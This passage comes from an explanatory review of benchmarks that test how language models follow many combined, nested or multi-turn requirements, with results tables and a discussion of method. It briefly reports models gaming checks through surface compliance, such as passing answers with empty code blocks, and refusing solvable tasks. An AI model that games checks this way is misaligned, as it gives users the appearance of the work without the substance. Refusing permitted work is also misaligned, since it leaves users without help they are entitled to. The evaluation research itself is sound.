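| Claude 4.7 Opus | 6 | 78.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 90.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 3 | 80.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 77.6% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 80.8% | 12.1% |
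| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 68.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 64.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2 | 56.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 62.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 56.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 48.4% | 14.7% |

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six requirements. This is true of only her two best models, since 12 of the 15 were already below half at level 3.

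The ranking also depends on how much each model is allowed to write. Most models could produce up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), including any visible reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384, and that change alone moved it from tenth place to second. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped below half at level 5 instead of level 3. Some of the low figures in the table therefore reflect answers that reached the token limit.

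### Three attempted remedies

Vasileva tried three ways of delaying the decline, each on three models.

Asking the models to plan before writing had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5 dropped below half one level sooner with a plan than without one. Two of the three models always wrote the plan, so the lack of a consistent effect wasn't because the models ignored the request.

In the second experiment, each model had to check and revise its own answer. This raised DeepSeek's task pass rate by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but did not raise Claude 4.7 Opus's.

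The third remedy was to let the model try five times and count the task as passed if any answer met every requirement. If a model passes a task with probability *p* and its attempts are unrelated, at least one of five succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

If five attempts at a task succeeded or failed independently, a 30% chance of success on one attempt would become an 83% chance that at least one succeeded. The actual improvement was about 22 to 24 points at its best, around two-fifths of what independence would predict. The five answers nearly always had different wording, but they tended to fail on the same tasks. In practice, someone would also need a way to tell which of the five was right.

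At best, self-correction and retries moved the halfway point by one or two requirements.

### Tasks that nobody can pass

The benchmark also includes 444 deliberately impossible tasks. In some, two requirements contradict each other directly, as when the answer must avoid the letter "e" but include the word "telephone". In others, the specific numbers conflict, as when the first letters of three sentences must spell a five-letter word. Most of the 444 combine many requirements that can't all be met at once.

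No model passed any of the impossible tasks, so the checking programs never wrongly approved an answer to one. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, models included the word 73% to 100% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. When an answer had to contain numbers but no digits, they usually left out the numbers. The results barely changed when Vasileva hid the letter contradiction among two, four or six ordinary requirements. When many requirements clashed, models tended to meet the easy ones, such as avoiding a particular word, and miss exact counts. Each kind of direct contradiction came in only three versions, so the finer comparisons are tentative.

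The most useful reply to an impossible request is to point out that it is impossible, but such a reply does not raise a model's pass rate. Counting refusals would not solve this problem, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused about half of the solvable tasks they failed, while the Llama models and Grok hardly ever refused anything.

### Why more tasks pass than the average suggests

At level 8, the models met about 41% of individual requirements and passed 5.7% of tasks. That pass rate is about 70 times the 0.08% (0.41⁸) expected if the models met each requirement independently of the others.

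A large part of the discrepancy comes from averaging the models before multiplying. If one model meets 80% of requirements and another meets 2%, their average is 41%. The first passes about 17% of eight-requirement tasks and the second passes none, so their average pass rate is about 8%. Raising rates to the eighth power greatly increases the ratio between high and low ones, so a single strong model can supply most of the passes.

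If we raise each model's own rate (last column of the table above) to the eighth power and average the 15 results, we get about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that.

Differences between requirement types are unlikely to explain the rest, because they mostly have the opposite effect. For a given average pass rate, a random mixture of easy and hard types lowers the number of full passes, since a task with six easy requirements and two that the model almost never meets will almost always fail. Type differences could raise the number only if easy types tended to appear in the same tasks, which the compatibility checker may cause to some extent. Vasileva compared the actual pass rate with the product of the pass rates of the particular requirements in each task, and at level 8 the actual rate was still about 4 points higher. She called the excess "synergy". It was 26 points at level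 1, where each task has only one requirement and synergy is impossible, so it must come partly from how she averaged the rates. She too concluded that it was a statistical artefact.

Successes and failures also cluster within answers. Vasileva measured this with a correlation that is 0 when two requirements fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. It averaged only 0.067, so she describes failures as nearly independent. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between requirements that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that counts sentences. But eight requirements make 28 pairs, and the weak correlations add up. The beta-binomial, a standard model, raises the expected figure to about 2.7% when every pair has a correlation of 0.067.

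| Assumption at level 8 | Tasks expected to pass |
|---|---|
| Every model meets 41%, failures independent | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own rate, failures independent | 1.5% |
| Each model has its own rate, slight correlation | 2.7% |
| Actual result | 5.7% |

A few models' answers tended to pass either nearly every requirement or almost none, which probably explains much of the remainder. The instructions asked for the final answer between tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied only 47% of the time. When it complied, its answers tended to pass everything. When it didn't, the programs graded its entire output, including its reasoning, and many requirements failed together. If each of its level 8 answers had passed either everything or nothing, its 30.2% would add 2 points to the average over 15 models. That is the most this pattern could add, but it shows that models can average 5.7% without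 any special skill at combining requirements. Refusals have the same effect because they fail nearly every requirement.

The pooled figures are therefore a poor guide to any single model. Someone choosing an assistant for tasks with eight requirements should look at each assistant's own task pass rate.

### Is the decline a phase transition?

In the subtitle, Vasileva calls the decline a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes. Some logic puzzles also have a phase transition. As random conditions are added, large puzzles go from almost always solvable to almost never solvable within a narrow range.

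In the pooled results, the curve Vasileva fitted to the task pass rate loses about 31% of its remaining value with each added requirement, so no level marks a sudden breakdown. The biggest drop in percentage points comes between one requirement and two. The level at which a model's task pass rate falls below 50% is a useful summary, but that cut-off is a convention, and a cut-off of 80% would put the "breakdown" earlier. Vasileva uses "breakdown" mainly for the widening gap between the requirement and task pass rates, and she accepts that multiplying the pass rates of individual requirements is enough to produce that gap.

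However, an average over 15 models can hide sudden drops in individual models. Claude 4.7 Opus met roughly 80% of requirements from level 1 to level 6, then fell to 44% by level 10. Kutomanov describes a similar pattern in IFScale, a benchmark in which models write a business report containing up to 500 given keywords. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then deteriorated quickly, whereas GPT-4.1 declined linearly and GPT-4o fell steeply from the beginning. Some models therefore seem to have a threshold, although the smooth average curve isn't evidence of one.

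### Understanding or reliability

The results mostly suggest that a level number reflects how many requirements a model can satisfy at once, rather than how complicated an instruction it can understand. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of requirements given one at a time and 80.2% of those given eight at a time. It evidently knew what the requirements meant but was less able to satisfy all of them in one piece of writing.

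Vasileva tried to measure this difference directly. Besides a pass or fail, her programs give each answer a partial score between 0 and 1. An answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails, but scores about 0.96. For each requirement type she then calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{average partial score} - \text{pass rate}$$

When every word had to be different, the average partial score was 78.6% and the pass rate was 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. When the answer had to reproduce a set of objects and their relations as structured data, the gap was 0.2 points, because models got it either entirely right or badly wrong. Vasileva takes a large gap to mean that the model understood the requirement but couldn't keep to it throughout the answer. In support of this, performance tended to decline faster on the types of requirement with larger gaps as she added other requirements (correlation −0.58).

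The interpretation is plausible for word counts, since a model rarely writes exactly 48 words by accident. It is much weaker for rules that ordinary writing already almost obeys. Most letters in any English paragraph are not "g", even without a rule against it. On the impossible tasks, the rule against a given letter had an average partial score of 98.4% and a pass rate of 32.9%. A partial score shows understanding only if it is clearly higher than the score of a text written without the rule.

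Large gaps also arise because a rule about every word gives the model a chance to fail at every word. If it gets each of 50 words right 98% of the time, its partial score is about 98%, but it passes only 36% of the time. The chances of success multiply across words just as they do across requirements, even though the test counts the rule as a single requirement. Kutomanov makes the same point about a ban on commas, which is broken whether the response contains one comma or twenty. Requirements therefore differ in difficulty, and a task with four of them can easily be harder than a task with eight.

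A pass or fail verdict can reveal little about a model's understanding, as two answers to the same task show. The task was to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted words and corrected mistakes, but it failed because two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences, repeated the first three in reverse order, and passed with a perfect partial score.

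Such shortcuts were common for a few requirements. When models had to include a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty ones, including every passing answer from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. These answers broke no rule, because the requirement didn't say what should go in the blocks, but they are clear cases of surface compliance. They occurred even though every check in the test was carefully designed.

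"Reliability" also needs some qualification, because five attempts turned far fewer failures into successes than they would have if the failures were just random slips. A model seems to fail repeatedly on particular combinations of requirements, even when it can handle each requirement separately.

### Comparing levels across tests

Since requirements differ so much, a level number means little outside the test that produced it. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned a single word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. Its success rate fell below half between 20 and 40 rules, compared with 7 for GPT-5.5 in Vasileva's test. The models are different, but the gap is probably due mainly to Eliav's easier rules.

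It is just as hard to measure progress between model generations by how many requirements the models can satisfy. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the paper that introduced IFScale, tested 20 models in 2025, and the best included 68% of 500 keywords. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun about a year later in which newer models handled roughly ten times as many. This large improvement in fitting keywords into a report doesn't imply that the same models could satisfy ten times as many of Vasileva's requirements.

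Kutomanov's solution is to make every requirement the same kind of task. The model gets a text of meaningless words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Each replacement can be checked separately, and no rule makes another harder to follow. GPT-4o mini could follow up to about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Uniform rules make load much easier to measure, but few people need an assistant to replace words in meaningless text, and the result doesn't show how many real requirements the model could manage.

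All of these tests join their requirements with "and". Vasileva notes that performance may decline differently with conditions, sequences and nested requirements, the kind of structure that COMPLEXIF and LIFT add.

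## Raising difficulty through nesting, scope and conversation

People usually give instructions with more structure than a plain list of conditions. They ask for things in a certain order, only if something is true, or only in one part of a document, and they add conditions partway through a conversation. Testers have built benchmarks for each of these cases.

### Order and conditions

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a benchmark of 1,150 human-written instructions that combine requirements in three ways. "And" requires several things at once, such as a news summary in bullet points and under 100 words. A "chain" requires several tasks in order. A "selection" sets different tasks for different conditions, and the model has to work out which condition holds. Any of these structures can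 be nested inside the others.

One instruction is to introduce a painting, the Mona Lisa, starting with a description of up to 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, the model should then describe the animal in detail in Chinese. If it doesn't, the model should give the year of the work, then its background, then its impact.

The annotators wrote yes-or-no questions for every instruction, ten for this one and 5,306 in total. Some questions depend on others. If *r* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and Dep(*q*) is the set of questions that question *q* depends on, the final verdict is

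$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

A model that says there is an animal in the Mona Lisa fails the fourth question and therefore the six after it, so it gets at most 3 out of 10, even if it mentions the right year. This is reasonable because good work on the wrong branch doesn't help the person who asked. When Wen and colleagues compared pairs of answers, the rule raised agreement with human preferences from 57.4% to 61.4%, which is still low. But an early mistake also loses more points in a chain than in a flat list under this rule, so harder instructions are not the only reason for lower scores on chains.

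A late-2023 version of GPT-4 earned a yes on 88.1% of questions for "and" instructions, 76.6% for chains, 76.5% for selections and 62.6% for the deepest mixtures of chain and selection. Those scores are dated, but one of the checks is still useful. Wen and colleagues changed only the condition in an instruction, for example by swapping the Mona Lisa for a painting of a galloping horse, and checked whether the model got every version in the group right. With nested conditions, GPT-4 did so for 14.9% of the groups. A model that always takes the first branch will sometimes be right by luck, but it can't pass this test.

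GPT-3.5's score fell from 68.2% to 65.2% when the instructions were broken into separate steps, perhaps because its early mistakes carried over into later steps.

### Requirements inside requirements

Software developers often want an answer in a format that another program can read, with rules for the whole answer, its sections and the fields inside them. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests such nested rules with 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. One prompt at depth 0 asks for a poem about a curious cat, all in lowercase. One at depth 1 asks for a rap about an abyss in which the section headed "Imagery" is in capitals.

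A depth 3 prompt asks for a riddle about the word "key". The answer must be a JSON object, which is a set of named fields. It must have a field called "target_audience" that contains another field called "Sources". "Sources" must hold exactly three different entries, with the second in lowercase.

A program follows the same path down through the answer. If it can't find "target_audience", everything that belongs inside that field fails too. A simpler checker would wrongly accept a required word anywhere in the answer, even when the section that should contain it is missing.

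| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% |
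| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 14.7% |

These are task pass rates. Every model's pass rate falls more at the first level of nesting than at any later one. Mao and Chen attribute this to training data that consists mostly of flat instructions, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

Depth is probably only part of the explanation, because deeper prompts also tend to have more requirements. The cat poem has one, and the riddle has about six. GPT-5.5 met 95.2% of single requirements at depth 0 and 59.8%, 59.7% and 66.9% at the next three depths. Beyond depth 1, the average requirement got no harder for it, so its task pass rate seems to have kept falling because it had to meet more requirements at once. The ranking also needs some caution, because Mao and Chen set only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to high reasoning effort and ran compressed versions of Gemma and Qwen.

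A model can also comply with the riddle prompt superficially, because none of its checkable conditions requires a riddle. An object containing only three invented sources would pass.

Nesting is common in real software, but it is rarely this deep. Mao and Chen looked at 606 prompts that asked for a particular format, all from applications on GitHub. About 68% had at least one level of nesting, but only 25 (4%) had three or more.

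### Requirements tied to one part of a document

A requirement for the introduction may not conflict with one for the conclusion. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested this with 784 tasks in which a model drafts a document from an outline. One task is to write an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships with three sections. The history section must trace the event's origins, be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other sections have their own rules, and the grader checks each rule only against the section it applies to.

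One useful experiment keeps the number of requirements in a section fixed and adds more elsewhere in the document. With each step up in density, the section's score fell by 0.4% for both Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Frontier models can apparently handle a long specification as if it were several short ones.

This helps explain Vasileva's much steeper decline, since all her requirements applied to the same short text. The number of rules that constrain the same words seems to matter more than the length of the instruction. However, a model can score highly on LIFT and still miss at least one rule in most long documents, because the score is a weighted share of requirements met.

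Goldstein and colleagues also wrote "flat" tasks, with no outline and with every rule covering the whole response. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the structured tasks but 0.71 on the flat ones, even though the flat tasks had far fewer requirements. Kimi K3's average also fell, from 0.95 to 0.84, but GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so flat tasks aren't harder for every model.

A rule about a whole document can be broken anywhere in it, which may account for some of the drop. Contradictory requirements may also contribute. The pipeline doesn't check a task's requirements against each other, so it can produce contradictions like the German section that has to use an English word three times. These are probably more common when all the rules apply to one text.

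### How COMPLEXIF builds a conversation

Xu and colleagues spread the requirements over a conversation. They start with requests from older benchmarks, and a language model strips each one down to the task itself. "Write a product description in 100 words with three headings" would become "write a product description".

The pipeline then draws one to three requirements from IFBench, a set of requirements that programs can check. Another language model plays the user and plans four to ten messages about the task. It may ask only for content, not format, so that its messages don't contradict the requirements.

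The first requirement goes into the opening message and any others go into later ones. A model rewrites each of these messages so that the requirement sounds natural. If the rewrite drops or changes a number or a quoted phrase, a program discards the task.

GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then plays the assistant. The simulated user adapts each message to the assistant's last reply, for instance by pointing out that an answer missed the request. At the end, the assistant model writes up to eight final answers, and Xu and colleagues keep the task only if at least one meets every requirement. This left 2,243 tasks. They then removed some unsuitable tasks and reduced the number with the most common requirement types, leaving 1,245.

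In one of these tasks, the user asks for a poem about nature and love in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted word. In the third message, the user asks that each sentence begin with the last word of the sentence before. In the fourth, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version, but both rules still apply. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro passed.

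The second half of the benchmark, the rubric split, has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as tone or persona. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the messages and the criteria, using AdvancedIF's prompts as patterns. In one task, the assistant plays a social media strategist whose knowledge of trends stops in early 2023. When the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024, the assistant should say that it doesn't know, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave confident advice.

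### More requirements, but not more turns

The table gives task pass rates for all 14 models. The first three columns of figures cover the tasks that programs check.

| Model | Program-checked tasks | One requirement | Three requirements | Rubric tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 59.3% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 44.3% | 22.8% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 40.7% | 15.3% | 76.5% |
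| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 38.6% | 13.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 38.6% | 12.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 37.5% | 10.2% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 34.9% | 10.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5% | 32.5% | 11.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 11.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1% | 27.2% | 9.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 25.5% | 7.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8% | 22.0% | 8.4% | 56.8% |
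| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 19.7% | 7.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

On average, the models passed 33.4% of program-checked tasks with one requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Individual requirements did not get harder to meet as their number grew; models met 33.4% of them in tasks with one requirement, 40.1% in tasks with two and about 38% in tasks with three.

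That is surprising given Vasileva's results, where each extra requirement made the others harder to meet. This may be because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a model could solve during construction. The model will usually fail when a task combines three difficult requirements, so the three-requirement tasks they kept probably contain easier ones. If so, the fall from 33.4% to 12.5% understates how much harder three randomly chosen requirements would be.

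Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns. The average pass rate rose by 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46. Models also met requirements given in the opening message about as often as those given just before the final answer.

Models passed many more tasks when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the task pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of the 9B version from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. By comparison, going from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 added only about 7 points. The Qwen models wrote about 700 tokens per answer without reasoning and more than 5,000 with it.

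In the table, the Claude models, the Gemini models and GPT-OSS reasoned before answering, but the other open-weight models did not. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would be near the top of the program-checked column.

### Fifty turns, or until the user gives up

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that models get worse as a conversation goes on. They collected requirements from real chats, such as being snarky, avoiding pronouns or always ending with "Thank you for asking". A simulated user states one or more of these requirements and asks 50 questions about an ordinary day, and a model judge grades every answer. They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

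| Requirements in force | Average drop, turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure compares answers under one requirement with answers under three, so it isn't purely an effect of length. Still, models did worse once the third requirement had arrived than when they had all three from the start.

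When the user replaced an old requirement with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So models can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they have trouble with instructions that have been in force for a while. In a few cases the conversation exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the opening requirement may have dropped out. Lost text can't explain the result in the last row, where every active requirement was at most 15 turns old.

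*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which the length of the conversation depends on the model's performance. The simulated user gives up after three failed turns in a row, and any success resets the count. Until then, the user adds, changes and drops requirements, and switches topic and comes back. The dinner host might set a word limit for the menu, turn to the invitations, and then return to the menu with a new limit.

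GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and got 14.1 of them completely right. Gemini 3.0 Pro lasted 16.4 turns and Mistral Large 3 only 7.9.

GPT-5 failed about 27% of its turns. If each turn failed independently with probability *q*, the expected number of turns before three failures in a row would be

$$\frac{q^{-3}-1}{1-q}$$

which is about 68 for GPT-5, far more than 19. Its failures evidently come in clusters. The simplest explanation is that a requirement usually stays in force on the next turn, so a model that can't meet it fails again. The instructions may also get harder as they build up.

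Jia and colleagues interpret steep losses at turns 4–5 and 11–12 as signs of a shared limit on complexity. The first loss is weak evidence because no conversation can end before its third turn, so models that fail from the start all drop out at about the same time. The stopping rule also lowers the recovery rate, the share of failed turns followed by a success, which was under 30% for every model. A model that fails once, recovers, and much later fails three times in a row scores only 33%.

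### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the range of turns covered. If the 26% drop in SEQUOR were spread evenly over the conversation, a model would lose between 3% and 4% of its score going from four turns to ten, or about one point on COMPLEXIF. The margin of error over those six turns is about five points either way, so Xu and colleagues could easily have missed a decline of that size.

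But accuracy in SEQUOR doesn't drop evenly. In the version where a new requirement arrives every ten turns, accuracy visibly falls and recovers within each stretch of ten, so range probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

The benchmarks also differ in who wrote the earlier answers. In SEQUOR, the tested model wrote them, so if it forgets to say "Thank you for asking" at turn 8, it may copy that omission at turn 9. In COMPLEXIF, a strong model wrote them in advance, and every tested model gets the same ones. In the poem task, these answers all follow the rules, so the tested model only needs to revise a correct draft. Xu and colleagues also score only the final answer, whereas Canaverde and colleagues and Jia and colleagues score every turn.

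COMPLEXIF's requirements are also more fiddly than SEQUOR's. Models fail most of them even right after the user states them, so scores have less room to fall when models forget. SEQUOR's requirements are mostly habits that a model can manage but has to keep up throughout the conversation.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. A model can still find an old instruction in a conversation of ordinary length, especially with good examples of it nearby, but it gradually stops following a standing rule once the conversation contains its own lapses. Rerunning SEQUOR with the model's earlier answers replaced by ones that follow the rules would test this. If the decline disappeared, the lapses would be the cause.

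### The solvability filter

Testers who combine requirements automatically have to avoid creating impossible tasks. COMPLEXIF keeps a task only if a strong model solves it within eight tries. This filter deals with the problem more convincingly than a list of known conflicts could, because every surviving task has at least one answer that passed every check.

The hardest level depends on what GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do. A task that the strong model solves 30% of the time has a 94% chance of being kept, while one that it solves 1% of the time has an 8% chance. A task that it never solves is discarded, even if a careful person could do it in ten minutes. The results therefore can't show that a new model has learned to do something that the models used to build the benchmark never could.

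Models still have some room to improve on the benchmark. In Xu and colleagues' analysis of 1,168 tasks, all 14 models failed the same 421. Existing models can solve these tasks, since GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved each of them at least once. But GPT-5.4, which solved most of the program-checked tasks during construction, is not among the 14, and those models had one try per task instead of eight.

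The choice of solver also affects the scores. Almost every model scored higher, by up to 12 points, on the tasks Claude Opus 4.6 had solved during construction than on those GPT-5.4 had solved. In the rubric split, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and criteria, was the only solver, and came first. Removing the tasks it couldn't solve was bound to help it, though it may also be the best model at such tasks.

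Xu and colleagues can make harder versions by adding requirements or turns and, presumably, by using a stronger solver. A score of 40% on a new version would not be comparable with 40% on the old one.

Other benchmarks use different methods to avoid conflicting requirements. Canaverde and colleagues kept a set of three requirements only if a model could satisfy all of them on at least 70% of sample tasks, and they used smaller models as solvers, which sets a lower ceiling on difficulty. Mao and Chen's program uses arithmetic to find conflicts. A headline that must contain "report" and "policy" needs at least 13 characters, so the program rejects any maximum length below that. This method doesn't tie difficulty to any model, but it works only for conflicts that someone can write as a rule. Jia and colleagues never combine two requirements from the same group, such as two different lengths,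 and otherwise let the tested model's performance determine how long a conversation lasts. Their conversations can keep getting longer as models improve, but nothing guarantees that the requirements at turn 40 are compatible.

COMPLEXIF's filter also guarantees less than it seems to, because the answer that qualified a task may comply only superficially. In the program-checked half, no check tests whether the poem is about love. Even the guarantee that a task has a passing answer holds only while the checking programs stay the same. When Xu and colleagues updated theirs to match the latest version of IFBench, the stored solutions to three tasks stopped passing.

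## Open-ended tasks with unstated requirements

The instructions in FollowBench, COMPLEXIF and similar tests state nearly everything the user wants, but people at work rarely give so much detail. A manager who types "Write up Friday's meeting for the client" leaves the assistant to work out the purpose (a record of what both sides agreed), the audience (people who missed the internal part of the discussion) and the standard of good work (about a page, with no jokes about the client's late payments). The instruction is easy to understand, but an answer can fail by missing any of several requirements that the manager didn't state.

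### Why several answers can be right

Zhou and Shbita call a task ill-defined if its goals, constraints or criteria are incomplete, ambiguous or subjective, so that there is no fixed standard for judging an answer. One of their examples is turning a written description into a sequence diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the messages that pass between them. If the description is of a customer logging in, one engineer might draw the database separately and another might treat it as part of the server. Both diagrams can be correct because the description doesn't specify how much detail to show.

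Which diagram is better depends on what the reader needs it for. Zhou and Shbita graded diagrams separately on criteria such as syntax, logic and completeness. Adjusting the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 67.7 to 80.6, but lowered its combined score. They suggest that improving the logic made something else worse, such as completeness. A developer hunting for a bug in the order of messages might prefer the new diagrams, while someone writing a manual might prefer the old ones. The combined score weights all the criteria equally, which may suit neither reader.

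### Everyday tasks with attachments

In *AgentIF-OneDay*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four agents (AI systems that can search the web and work with files). Their benchmark has 104 tasks from work, study and daily life, with 767 scoring points in total.

The user gives an explicit workflow in 54% of the tasks. In one, the user is planning a trip from New York to NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. The agent must confirm the venue on the official website, cross-check it elsewhere, confirm the dates and deadlines, and look for a detailed schedule before it proposes a cheap itinerary and a fast one. The user states every step, but the agent can easily skip one.

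Another quarter of the tasks have instructions hidden in attachments. In one, a user with an iPhone 13 Pro Max asks for the cheapest way to get an iPhone 17 Pro Max and attaches a PDF. The agent must work out from the PDF that the total cost depends on the new phone's price, the old phone's trade-in value, and the cost of the carrier's plan over its full term.

The remaining 21% require the agent to revise earlier work. One user supplies a venue's floor plan and a spreadsheet of rules, including rules about visibility and which things must be close together or far apart. The agent has to rearrange the plan to meet every rule while keeping it readable and leaving people room to walk.

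### From request to score

In one of the hidden-instruction tasks, the user asks for a slide deck about the articles that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* during a certain period. The request doesn't describe the format, so the agent has to infer it from an attached deck, in which each article's opening slide has an image and, in the bottom left corner, a citation marker.

A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, decides whether the result meets each item in the task's rubric. Most items add points, but about 27% are penalties for mistakes such as delivering the wrong type of file. If $S^{+}$ is the number of points earned, $S^{-}$ the number lost and $S^{\max}$ the most an agent could earn, the score for the task is

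$$s = \frac{\max(0,\; S^{+} - S^{-})}{S^{\max}}$$

Suppose the rubric for the slides offers six points: two for finding every article, and one each for accurate summaries, the right journal, the images and the citation markers. It deducts one point for irrelevant material. These values are invented, but the mistakes described here are real. The ChatGPT agent followed the format fairly well but listed too few articles. If it did everything else right, it would score 4/6, or 0.67. Genspark, another agent, left out one citation marker and put irrelevant information on two slides. If those were its only faults, it would score (5 − 1)/6, also 0.67. Most users would probably prefer Genspark's deck, because they can delete irrelevant text in a minute but can't easily tell which articles are missing.

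The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

| Agent | All tasks | Explicit workflow | Hidden instructions | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 0.645 | 0.661 | 0.610 | 0.646 |
| Genspark | 0.635 | 0.577 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.626 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.689 |
| MiniMax Agent | 0.562 | 0.525 | 0.510 | 0.717 |

The agents date from December 2025. The top three are only 0.019 apart, or about two tasks out of 104, so their order means little.

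Chen, Wu and colleagues say current agents are weakest at inferring hidden conditions, but their scores don't clearly support this. The four agents averaged 0.613 on hidden instructions and 0.592 on explicit workflows. Three of the four also scored at least 0.1 higher on tasks with attachments than on tasks without them. Although an attachment can contain a hidden requirement, it can also help the agent understand what the user wants.

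The judge agreed with people on 80.1% of 171 criteria from 28 tasks, while GPT-5.1 in the same role agreed on 63.8%. Many of the disagreements were about qualities such as "conciseness" and "design sense", which are part of the unstated standard of good work.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes everyday requests vague. Its guidelines required questions with "a single, unambiguous correct answer". The pipeline that generates further tasks drops vague requests or makes them concrete. For example, "Analyze market trends" might become an instruction to calculate yearly growth. The pipeline also replaces phrases such as "last week" and "nearby" with fixed dates and places. These changes make grading more repeatable, but a user who asks for an analysis of market trends relies on the assistant to decide what is worth calculating.

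### Trying again after feedback

Outside a test, an assistant that misses an unstated requirement usually gets another chance because the user complains. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meeseeks, a benchmark built around this kind of exchange. After each answer, the grader lists the requirements the model missed and explains why, for example that a story has 410 words instead of 400 and doesn't mention a wolf. The model then answers the original request again, with three attempts in all.

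Meeseeks tests whether a model can correct its answer after being told what is wrong with it. The model has to fix the mistake without breaking something that was already right. For example, adding a missing wolf to a story that is already too long makes the length harder to fix. Vasileva also asked models to revise their answers, but they had to find the mistakes themselves.

| Model | Task pass rate, first attempt | Second | Third |
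|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 48.2% | 61.3% | 69.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6% | 48.5% | 54.7% |
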